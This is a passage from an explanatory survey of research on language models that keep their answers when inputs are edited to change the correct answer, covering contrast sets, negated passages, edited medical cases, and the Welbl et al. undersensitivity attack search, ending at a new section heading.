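Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested whether models notice word order in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They made 100 shuffled versions of each test item, with no word of the premise or hypothesis left in its original position, and gave them to models trained on ordinary MNLI text. RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model of the same type as BERT, gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the items. Its accuracy on the unshuffled items was 90.6%.

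Requiring only one correct answer out of 100 shuffled versions is a very generous measure. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would score practically 100%, because its chance of missing all 100 times is (2/3)¹⁰⁰. A model that completely ignored word order would give every version the same label as the original, so it would score its ordinary accuracy, 90.6%. The extra eight points in the 98.7% result come from items where shuffling turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is a sign that order did affect the output.

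The average rates are more informative. RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions of items it had labelled correctly in normal order. For items it had first got wrong but got right in at least one shuffled version, the figure was 38.3%. Across both groups, it labelled about 67% of the shuffled versions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that ignored word order would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. InferSent, an older model without this kind of pretraining, was closer to that pattern, with 84.2% on the first group.

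Neighbouring words that stay together after shuffling explain only part of this effect. When very few pairs stayed together, the pretrained models still gave the correct label about 66% of the time. The effect also appears in Chinese, where RoBERTa-large had a rate of 72.6% on the first group in one dataset.

The answer the model should have given is less clear. Sinha and colleagues point out that entailment is technically undefined for sentences without a meaning. As with deleted words, a reader might settle on "neutral", which is often the original label. Another reader might put the words back in order, which is not hard for "Bars restaurants are There and to close boats", one of the shuffled hypotheses.

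Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs to test how well people could recover the original labels, and scored 58.1% and 37.8%. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa-large labelled correctly, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The better expert scored 64.9% on the half that came from items the model also got right in normal order. Some shuffled pairs evidently keep enough information to support the original label, and it is reasonable for the model to choose that label for those pairs. The pretrained models' confidence is harder to justify, because they put most of their probability on a single label for the shuffled MNLI and SNLI pairs they labelled correctly, while the experts found many such pairs hard to judge.

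Random shuffling also rarely gives a sentence a new meaning. "The lawyer sued the doctor" and "The doctor sued the lawyer" use the same words to describe different events, but most random orders of those words make no sense. A better test needs edits that change the correct answer to a known new one, and these are hard to make automatically.

### Small edits written by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew the ten datasets well, and in most cases had created them, write the edits. The researchers changed test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed, and called each group of similar items a contrast set. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, to avoid targeting the weaknesses of one system. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

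In one item, the model must give the order of two events in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The table shows results for six of the datasets. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answered every item correctly, including the original.

| Dataset and task | Model | Edited items | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
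|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | BERT | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is a statement for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | CogCompTime2.0 | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage (F1) | MTMSN | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
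| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | Biaffine + ELMo | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether the edited items were simply harder or less clear, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions on each of four datasets. Human accuracy barely changed on IMDb (94.3% to 93.9%) or PERSPECTRUM (91.5% to 90.3%). On Quoref, where readers must work out whom a passage refers to, the human score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so harder or noisier questions may explain some of the model's 15.1-point drop.

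On MATRES or DROP, a model that gets an edited item wrong may have changed its answer to another wrong one, so not every such error is undersensitivity. IMDb has only two labels and one edited version per review, so a model that was right before the edit and wrong after it must have kept its label. BERT was right on 93.8% of the original reviews and on both versions of 77.8%. If the first figure holds for the reviews the researchers edited, BERT kept its old label on about 17% of those it had first judged correctly.

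Its accuracy fell by only 9.6 points, but this understates the problem. When an edit reverses the correct label, a model's wrong answer becomes right if it doesn't change, and these cases offset some of the failures. The IMDb edits were also easy to notice because they often changed several phrases in one review, for example turning gags from "copious" into "hilarious" and a promising premise into a perfect one.

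The parser in the last row of the table was much more rigid. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Guessing at random between these two reasonable choices for each sentence would get both sentences right 25% of the time, but the parser got both right 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a preference for each combination of verb, noun and preposition, and almost never changed it in response to the rest of the phrase. The same parser design scored 95.7% on a standard test, where such combinations are too rare for the fault to appear.

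### Stories rewritten to reverse the answer

Yes/no questions allow the same kind of calculation for reading comprehension. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, rewrote passages by hand so that "yes" became "no" or the reverse, which they call a negation intervention. They edited passages for 275 questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about stories, and 159 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In CoQA, they first cut off everything after the sentence with the decisive evidence, so that later text could not give away the original answer. (The same study also deleted the evidence altogether.)

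They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all fine-tuned for question answering, and two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the edit, and the share of questions it answered correctly both times.

| Model | CoQA: before | HotpotQA: before | CoQA: after | HotpotQA: after | CoQA: both | HotpotQA: both |
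|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2% | 68.6% | 58.9% | 39.0% | 41.5% | 8.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| XLNet-base | 85.1% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 37.1% | 52.0% | 6.9% |
| XLNet-large | 90.2% | 84.3% | 68.7% | 47.8% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 88.0% | 79.2% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 53.5% | 31.4% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 94.2% | 90.0% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 50.9% |

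On CoQA, all six fine-tuned models lost about 20 points, and the two InstructGPT models lost 27 and 33 points. On HotpotQA, the InstructGPT models lost about 30 points each.

As with the film reviews, the drop in accuracy understates how often a model failed to respond to the edit. RoBERTa-large answered 94.2% of the CoQA questions correctly before the edit but only 67.3% correctly both before and after it, so the edit led to a wrong answer on 29% of the questions it had first got right. For text-davinci-003 the figure was 40%. On a yes/no question, a wrong answer after the edit will usually mean that the model kept its original answer, although the fine-tuned models could also return a span from the passage.

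The small models did much worse on HotpotQA. A model that never changed its answer would be right on exactly one version of every question, so its accuracies on the original and edited versions would add up to 100%. They add up to 106.9% for XLNet-base and 107.6% for BERT-base. Most of these questions ask whether two people or things share a property, and a typical edit changed one nationality from American to Australian. XLNet-base and BERT-base seem to have almost entirely ignored whether the two matched.

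Despite the name, most of the edits were not simple negations. The edit added or removed "no" or "not" in only 72 of the 275 CoQA stories, and was limited to that change in only about 25. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that inserting a bare negation often made a story incoherent, which could have alerted a model that something was wrong. RoBERTa-large failed to switch on six of the roughly 25 questions with a simple negation, nearly a quarter, and on 67 of the roughly 250 others, or 27%. These counts give little reason to think that it found plain negation easier, although Chaturvedi and colleagues report that models could generally handle the simple cases because those made up only six of RoBERTa-large's 73 failures on CoQA.

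Edits written for a particular question are much safer than edits made by a rule, but a few of the new answers are still debatable. In one news story, an official said that someone had apparently kicked in a door, and the question was whether the house was broken into. In the edited story, the door was open, so the killers might have been invited in. The intended answer is "no", though a careful reader could say that the story doesn't give enough information to decide. "Yes" is hard to justify on either reading, so a model that still answers "yes" is undersensitive.

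### Patient histories with one decisive change

Medical diagnosis suits the same test because two diseases can share most symptoms and differ in one or two. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient histories covering 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking to a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. They made each pair in four steps.

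1. They selected a case from an existing dataset in which the true diagnosis and its closest rival had almost the same estimated probability, less than half a percentage point apart.
2. A language model turned the list of symptoms into a history told by the patient.
3. A language model replaced the findings that pointed to the true disease with findings that pointed to the rival, and left the rest of the history alone.
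4. Three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the result. The pair stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed that the new history pointed to the rival disease.

The main score, the "bias trap rate", is the share of pairs in which a model gave the altered history the same diagnosis as the original, counting only pairs whose original history it diagnosed correctly. This matches the definition of undersensitivity, including the condition that the model must be right at first. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested 17 systems, six of which appear below.

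| Model | Original history correct | Both histories correct | Kept the old diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |

The first two columns are shares of all pairs, and the last is a share of the pairs in the first column. This last rate ranged from 36.7% to 66.1% across the 17 systems. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest rate, but it diagnosed only 14.9% of the original histories correctly, so its rate is based on far fewer cases.

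A rate near 50% does not by itself show that a model is fixed on its old diagnosis, because the cases were close calls from the start. A model that guessed between the right two diseases would keep its old diagnosis half the time, but it would also switch to the correct new one half the time. GPT-5 switched correctly in only 29% of the cases it had first got right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. Both clearly favored the old diagnosis, which guessing would not explain. Both moved to a third disease in about 19% of these cases.

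Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked the edits with models and also had four physicians review 1,500 of the pairs for plausibility, consistency and the correctness of both diagnoses. The physicians passed 96.1% of them, so faulty edits could account for a few percentage points of the trap rate, but not most of it.

Three of the 17 systems had also judged the edits, yet they kept the old diagnosis in 46% to 61% of the cases they had first got right. When judging, they considered whether a history pointed to one named disease, whereas in the test they had to find the diagnosis themselves. This suggests that a model can often recognise the decisive finding when a question directs it there and still fail to use it otherwise. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning completely ignored the decisive symptoms.

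In another medical test, the model makes the edit itself. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. After a model answered, they gave it one of the other options, and it had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. It then had to answer the new version. In one successful example, the question was how much heparin to give a 50-kilogram patient. MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units, and then answered 3,000.

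Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts and answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 succeeded in 10.0% of its attempts and answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly. In the most common type of failure (385 cases), the model repeated its original answer after the edit.

Many of those 385 cases may not be undersensitivity. In one, the right answer was a finding typical of a chronic bowel disease. GPT-4o mini was supposed to edit the question so that a different finding became correct, but it changed the patient from a man to a woman instead. The patient's sex had no bearing on the question, so h(x′) was still equal to h(x), and the answer rightly stayed the same.

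The checks in this study cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. An automated judge, usually GPT-4o mini itself, scored how realistic each change was, and it gave the change of sex the top score. No clinician reviewed the edits. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and a small change may not have been enough to make that option correct. The test is better evidence about whether models can identify the facts an answer depends on than about whether they respond when those facts change.

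### One altered sentence in a long document

People increasingly use language models to score other texts, and a model that misses a change of meaning may pass a faulty summary or treat two conflicting documents as duplicates. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how much one altered sentence affects a model's scores. They took extracts of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia articles and changed one sentence in each by rule, inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. Seven models scored how similar in meaning the original and altered extracts were, from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

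All seven models penalised negation most and the "and"/"or" swap least, but the size of the penalties varied widely. When the extract was a single sentence and the other text was its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the scoring instructions, a score above 50 means the similarities outweigh the differences. The gap between negation and the "and"/"or" swap was 37 points for GPT-4o but only 5 or 6 for the GPT-5.6 models.

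The altered sentence affected scores less in longer extracts. When one sentence in an extract of 15 to 19 sentences was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, and GPT-4o scored 16% of them that high. A program that treats pairs scoring 90 or more as duplicates would miss almost all of these negations if it used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, but would catch most of them with GPT-4o.

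A score in the nineties from GPT-5.6 Sol is still a fair measure of overall similarity, because changing one sentence in 19 leaves about 95% of the sentences identical. There is no agreed correct score, and Aksoy and colleagues say they are not ranking the judges. A better test is whether an altered extract scores lower than an exact copy. Gemma 4 gave exact copies a score of 100 in over 99% of cases, while its scores for negated extracts averaged 81. The study made this comparison only for Gemma 4, so a score near 100 from GPT-5.6 Sol could mean either that it missed the change or that it detected the change and treated it as minor.

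When Aksoy and colleagues placed the altered sentence among sentences from an unrelated article, the average score rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and edit. One explanation is that a negated sentence often contradicts its original surroundings, which makes the change matter more. People tend to make the opposite error, overlooking an alteration that fits the topic, but the comparison is loose because the judges could see both versions.

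A program made the edits, and some were poor. In one example, it replaced the name of Cleopatra's ancestor with "Cleopatra", which made her her own descendant. Swapping "and" for "or" can also leave a sentence with nearly the same meaning, so a high score after that edit may be correct. The negations are more reliable, but all of them insert the word "not", so a judge could give the negated sentences low scores by reacting to that word, without working out what the sentences now mean.

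The wording of the task also changed the results. Removing the descriptions of the score bands from the instructions raised Gemma 4's average score for negated extracts from 81 to 91. Using a rubric that reserves high scores for equivalent documents lowered it to 64.

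## How does an undersensitivity attack find its inputs?

An undersensitivity attack searches for an edit that changes the input's meaning but makes the model give the same answer with higher confidence. Welbl and colleagues introduced it for extractive reading comprehension, where the attack leaves the passage unchanged and tries many replacement words in the question.

The attack may search through thousands of changes to a single question, so its success rates tend to be much higher than the failure rates in tests with fixed edits, and the two are not comparable.

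### Two sets of replacement words

Welbl and colleagues considered two other ways to get altered questions. The first was to borrow questions about other passages, which rarely worked. In one case where it did, BERT answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at 0.78 confidence, then gave the same answer at 0.84 confidence to "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?" The second was to generate new questions from scratch, which tends to produce ungrammatical text. They instead kept the original question and swapped words in it.

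The perturbation space is the set of all questions that the permitted swaps can produce. Welbl and colleagues built two such spaces.

Part-of-speech swaps replace a word with another of the same grammatical class. In the paper's example, "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the SQuAD 2.0 training set, where an automatic tagger found an average of 2,337 words per class. The search skipped classes where a swap often changed little or broke the grammar, such as determiners and punctuation. The skipped classes include past-tense verbs, so the experiments could not have produced the "betrayed" example. They also include prepositions, so the search could not change "before" to "after".

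Entity swaps replace a named entity, such as a person, place, organisation, date or amount, with another of the same type. For example, "Italy" might become "Las Vegas" because the tagger puts countries and cities in the same type. The lists of replacements held an average of 5,126 entities per type.

An undersensitivity attack can replace a word in the question with one drawn at random from a long list, because such a swap will usually change the meaning. Searches for oversensitivity need edits that preserve the meaning, so they depend on synonym dictionaries or automatic paraphrases, which are incomplete and contain mistakes. A random swap may still leave the right answer unchanged or produce a question that makes no sense.

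### The success condition

Let x be the passage with its original question, x′ the same passage with an altered question, and ŷ the model's answer to x. The attack succeeds if the model gives the same answer to x′ and

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

This is the reverse of the requirement that Welbl, Huang and colleagues set for deletions.

The attack requires more than an unchanged answer, because it also excludes edits that lower the model's confidence. Suppose an edit leaves the answer the same but lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.55. The model is undersensitive by the basic definition, since f(x′) = f(x), but the drop in confidence shows that the edit had some effect, and the attack does not count it. The attack also excludes a fall from 0.98 to 0.97, which is hardly a response at all, so it misses some real undersensitivity.

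The inequality alone doesn't guarantee an unchanged answer, although Welbl and colleagues call it a sufficient criterion in their preprint. If the probability of the old answer rises from 0.38 to 0.40, another answer could still have a probability of 0.45 and replace it. This cannot happen if the old answer's original probability was at least 0.5, because it then has more than half of the total probability after the edit.

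### The search and its cost

The search has three settings. The beam width b is the number of altered questions it keeps after each round, the radius ρ is the maximum number of rounds, and η is the maximum number of replacements it tries for each question it is altering.

1. Run the model on the original question, and record its answer and confidence.
2. Draw up to η replacements at random from the list for the right class or type, and run the model on each altered question.
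3. For each altered question, compute Δ = P(ŷ | x′) − P(ŷ | x). If Δ is above zero for any of them, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise, keep the b questions with the highest Δ, draw new replacements for each, and repeat for up to ρ rounds.

Two rounds can turn "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" into "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?"

The search runs the model at most b·ρ·η times per question, which is 7,680 times with b = 5, ρ = 6 and η = 256. The first round has only one question to alter, so six full rounds actually take 256 + 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,656 runs. The search stops early if it succeeds.

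Even 7,680 runs cover very little of the search space. If a question contains two named entities and each has 5,126 possible replacements, there are about 26 million ways to replace both.

Feng and colleagues relied on gradients, whereas Welbl and colleagues ran the model on every altered question. This second method is slower but exact, and the attacker needs only the probabilities of the model's answers, not access to its weights.

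### The Fort Caroline example

In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline, a French fort, and rename it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with a confidence of 0.98.

Candidate edits included replacing "Fort Caroline" with "Fort Knox" and "Spanish" with "Hungarian". The successful attack replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", producing the question "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" The passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer, so a reader would decline to answer. BERT still answered "San Mateo", and its confidence rose to 0.99, which makes Δ 0.01.

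The rise is tiny, but it matters more that confidence did not fall. The words "renamed" and "Spanish attack" were apparently enough for BERT to choose the span, regardless of which entity the question was about. The example also shows that swaps don't always preserve entity type. Here a person replaced a fort, presumably because the tagger mistook "Fort Caroline" for a person's name.

### How often the attack succeeded

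Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-large on 95% of the SQuAD 2.0 training set and attacked it on the official development set, whose articles the model had not seen. The success rate is the share of questions for which the search found at least one attack. It excludes questions on which the model abstained before any edit, since altering an unanswerable question usually leaves it unanswerable.

| Model | Dataset | Swap | Search settings | Success rate |
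|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Part of speech | η = 32, ρ = 1 | over 60% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Part of speech | larger budgets | up to 95% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Entity | η = 32, ρ = 1 | 34% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD 2.0 | Entity | η = 256, ρ = 6 | 54.7% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | Entity | η = 256, ρ = 6 | 34.5% |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | Entity | η = 32, ρ = 1 | 70% |
| BERT-base | NewsQA | Entity | η = 256 | 37.3% |

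The two entity results for BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 suggest that its vulnerability is concentrated in certain questions. With 32 tries, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions. If every swap had the same independent chance of success on every question, 256 tries would raise that rate to 1 − 0.66⁸, or about 96%. The actual rate was 54.7%, even with five further rounds. Evidently, one of the first few swaps succeeds on some questions, while thousands fail on others.

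The attack succeeded about twice as often on SQuAD 1.1 as on SQuAD 2.0 with the same settings. Models trained on SQuAD 1.1 cannot abstain, so the difference suggests that training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions makes models less vulnerable. Even with that training, a very small search succeeds on a third of the answered questions.

The NewsQA figure comes from a smaller version of BERT, so it doesn't show that questions about news are safer. The larger budget also made little difference on NewsQA, where 32 replacements per step already gave a rate of 34.2%.

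The replacement entities came from text that the SQuAD model had seen in training, which could have made them unusually effective. To check this, Welbl and colleagues collected a second set from elsewhere in Wikipedia that shared no entities with the first. The success rate at η = 256 was 51.7%, only three points lower than with the first set, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular list.

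### How many of the attacks were valid?

Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind, all from searches with η = 256 and ρ = 6, to see how many of the edits had changed the right answer.

| Result of inspection | Part-of-speech swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent meaning | 24% | 5% |
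| Same right answer as before | 15% | 5% |

A typical valid attack changed "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" to ask about Tuvalu. One invalid entity swap changed "annual" carriage fees to "every year" carriage fees. The new question was ungrammatical, but the right answer was still £30 million, so BERT was right to keep it. A part-of-speech swap changed "part" to "achievement" in a question about which plateau the left part of Warsaw is on. The objection to input reduction applies here too, because nobody has defined the right response to nonsense. Welbl and colleagues still find it remarkable that confidence can rise on such questions, but they based the rest of their study on entity swaps.

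Multiplying each success rate by its share of valid attacks gives a rough estimate of how many questions have a valid attack:

- Part-of-speech swaps: 95% × 0.51 ≈ 48%
- Entity swaps: 54.7% × 0.84 ≈ 46%

The 40-point gap between the two kinds of swap almost disappears, so most of the apparent advantage of part-of-speech swaps seems to come from faulty edits.

Both estimates are uncertain. Only 100 attacks were inspected, so sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way for the 51% and 7 points for the 84%. The calculation also assumes that the 95% rate came from a search like the one inspected. The true rates may be higher, because the search stops at its first successful edit. If that edit is faulty, the question may still have a valid one, and Welbl and colleagues often found several successful edits for a question.

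On the other hand, the labelling was sometimes generous. Edits counted as valid included replacing "legitimacy" with "digimon", a kind of cartoon monster, in "What does the EU's legitimacy rest on?", and replacing "Christian" with "Girlish" in a question about the percentage of Victorians who are Christian. The original answers are clearly wrong for the edited questions, but these questions are hardly more natural than the ones labelled incoherent.

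The success rates also include questions that the model got wrong before the edit. Its original answer was an exact match for only 56.4% of the vulnerable questions, although F1 was 69.6, so some of the other answers were partly right. If a model answers an unanswerable question and the edited version is also unanswerable, then h(x′) = h(x), so repeating the answer is an error but not undersensitivity as defined earlier.

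Software testers faced the same validity problem in machine translation. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues (2020) replaced one word at a time in 200 English news sentences and looked for edits that left the translation unchanged. They used BERT to generate replacements that fitted the context and two online dictionaries to help filter out synonyms. In one case, the Chinese translations of "The South has emerged as a hub" and "The South has died as a hub" were identical.

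The method flagged 799 unchanged translations across Google Translate and Bing, each translating into Hindi and Chinese. Only 452 of them (56.6%) were real errors, close to the 51% for part-of-speech swaps, even though the filtering was much more careful. Gupta and colleagues raised the share to 100% with a stricter filter on similarity of meaning, but that left only 28 errors.

The flagged cases were also rare. The method produced about 24,000 altered sentences and tested each in four combinations of translator and language, so fewer than 1% of the edits left a translation unchanged. An unchanged translation is a much harder condition to meet than an unchanged short span, because every word of the sentence must stay the same.

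### Which questions are vulnerable?

Welbl and colleagues report that BERT was more vulnerable to entity swaps on questions where its original confidence was lower. That confidence averaged 72.9% on questions where a swap succeeded and 83.8% on questions where none did. After the successful swaps, average confidence on the vulnerable questions rose to 78.2%.

The success condition accounts for some of this link. Many edits could raise a confidence that starts at 0.60, but if it starts at 0.998, an edit has to leave it almost unchanged. Some edits do, as when a question about an ethnic neighbourhood in Fresno became one about Kilbride and confidence in "Chinatown" rose from 0.998 to 0.999. But even if edits changed a model's confidence only slightly and at random, the model would fail the test more often on questions where its confidence had more room to rise.

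Welbl and colleagues also report that BERT is less accurate on vulnerable questions, with an exact match of 56.4% compared with 73.0% on the whole dataset. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the whole dataset includes many unanswerable questions on which BERT rightly abstained, and the attack excludes those cases. Of every 100 questions in the dataset, about 50 have an answer, and BERT got about 35 exactly right. It also wrongly answered about 12 of the other 50. Its exact match on all the questions it answered was between about 56% and 69%, depending on how often it abstained on answerable ones. The real gap is therefore between almost nothing and 13 points.

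Vulnerability also varies with the type of question. Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the resistant ones. If these shares come from the search with a 54.7% success rate, about 47% of "what" questions were vulnerable, compared with about 62% of all others. Welbl and colleagues suggest that a model can often answer a "where" or "when" question by finding a place or a date and ignoring the rest of the question. "What" indicates less about the kind of answer needed, so the model may have to read further. The difference in rates supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

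Attacks succeeded with many types of entity, but questions naming countries, cities and other political units were especially vulnerable. Welbl and colleagues suggest this is because the word vectors for such places lie close together, which makes the places hard to tell apart. This explanation is tentative because the evidence for the clustering comes from older word vectors, which are fixed for each word, whereas BERT adjusts a word's vector to its context.

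Vulnerable questions were slightly longer, at 12.3 tokens on average compared with 11.1. Longer questions are more likely to contain a named entity, and a search for entity swaps only works on questions that have one. The difference in length may therefore be due more to how the attack works than to the model.

### Do attacks transfer between models?

RoBERTa was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT under the same search. BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, that figure would be close to 54.7%.

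The exact edits transferred much less well. When Welbl and colleagues gave BERT the altered questions that had worked on RoBERTa, only 17.5% met the success condition. The two results suggest that vulnerability depends largely on the question and its passage, while the particular replacement that raises confidence depends on the model. But the 17.5% excludes edits that left BERT's answer unchanged and lowered its confidence slightly, so more of the edits may have exposed undersensitivity in both models.

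### Searches on other classifiers

In the same year, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, described a related attack on models that judge whether two texts have the same meaning. They call it the inverse of the usual attack because it searches for very different inputs that produce similar outputs. It builds a new text from scratch instead of editing an existing one. For a target sentence x, it works in three steps.

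1. It treats each position in the new text as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, and uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the model's similarity score rises.
2. A beam search replaces each mixture with a real word.
3. It repeats both steps until the score stops improving.

To keep the text unrelated to x, the search excludes the main words of x and the 500 to 2,000 words most similar to x by the model's own scores.

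Song and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of sentences that were true paraphrases, replacing one sentence of each pair with the invented text. The correct label then changes from "paraphrase" to "not a paraphrase", so a model that still predicts "paraphrase" is undersensitive. The attack succeeded on 97.8% of pairs with BERT on one dataset and on 97.3% with RoBERTa on another. The models' average scores were 0.93 and 0.98 for the invented texts, higher than the 0.87 and 0.90 for the true paraphrases.

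Most of these texts were gibberish. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, one began "Pay off your mortgage" and ended "marijuana scarcity prince". The word "marijuana" is clearly related to the question despite the ban, but no reader would mistake the text for a paraphrase. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability could remove 90% of the gibberish without rejecting any genuine sentences in the paraphrase data.

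A second version of the search also rewarded fluent wording. It succeeded on 98.6% of pairs with BERT and 88.8% with RoBERTa. The filter no longer worked well on these texts. On BERT's dataset, a threshold that removed 90% of them would also have removed 94.9% of the genuine sentences.

Of the gibberish texts that fooled BERT, 64.5% also fooled another copy of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, but none fooled RoBERTa. Entity swaps did transfer to some extent from a RoBERTa model to a BERT model, though on a different task, possibly because an entity swap leaves most of a real question in place and both models may rely on the same remaining words.

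Most other work on classifiers has edited inputs by rule. Chen and colleagues used antonyms to attack models for natural language inference and paraphrase detection. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) examined automatic essay scorers, whose marks can stay almost the same after large changes to an essay's content. To explain this over-stability, it used gradients to find the words that mattered most to a score.

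*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) used entity and antonym swaps to produce training data. People rated the questions as more readable and more closely related to the passage than those from the best earlier method. This suggests that simple swaps can produce good questions when no search selects for a model's mistakes.

### Has anyone attacked large language models this way?

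The attack has few direct successors. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on large language models that replaces words in natural questions, requires the right answer to change, and searches for cases where the model becomes more confident in the old answer. Several related studies each have some of these features.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for garbled prompts that make a language model behave much as it does with an ordinary prompt. It took 100 documents that the model had written in response to the ordinary prompt, then looked for another prompt that made those documents as probable as possible. Many of the prompts it found were unintelligible to people, yet they also worked on other models, including proprietary ones. The search shows that very different inputs can have similar effects, but not that the model should have behaved differently, since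 a garbled prompt has no agreed correct response.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a component that handles requests before they reach the language model. To save computation, some services store past replies and reuse them when a new request looks similar enough. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The attack searches for a request that the service will wrongly match with a different one, and it hijacked the reply in 86% of attempts. The whole system is undersensitive in these cases because it gives the same reply to requests that need different ones. But the fault lies in the matching step, and the language model may never receive the second request.

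Most attack research still looks for oversensitivity. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacker to rewrite inputs while preserving their meaning, and reduces a model's accuracy on natural language inference to 2% within 20 queries. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) studies systems that answer questions from a database of facts. It includes an edit that swaps the main entity in a question so that the right answer changes, but classifies this as a diagnostic test and uses "attack" only for edits that keep the right answer the same.

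The original attack is difficult to apply to large language models in practice. Many services return only text, without the probabilities that guide the search and define its success. An attacker could estimate these by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but measuring a change as small as the one from 0.98 to 0.99 would take thousands of replies for each candidate edit. Free-form answers also require a rule for deciding when two replies are the same. Open-weight models do give attackers access to the probabilities, so the field's priorities probably also help explain the lack of studies applying the attack to large language models.

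## What do models answer when the decisive evidence is removed?

Some tests delete the evidence a reader needs to work out the correct answer, such as the only sentence in a story about where somebody went, whereas input reduction deletes the words that matter least to the model. Once the evidence is gone, the model should abstain or give whatever different answer the remaining text supports. If it repeats its old answer, it is undersensitive.

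These tests mostly avoid the objection that nobody has defined a right response to nonsense, because the remaining text is usually ordinary prose. Their weakness is that a model can repeat its old answer for several reasons. It may have memorized or guessed the answer, or the deletion may have left some of the evidence behind.

### Models that never saw the evidence

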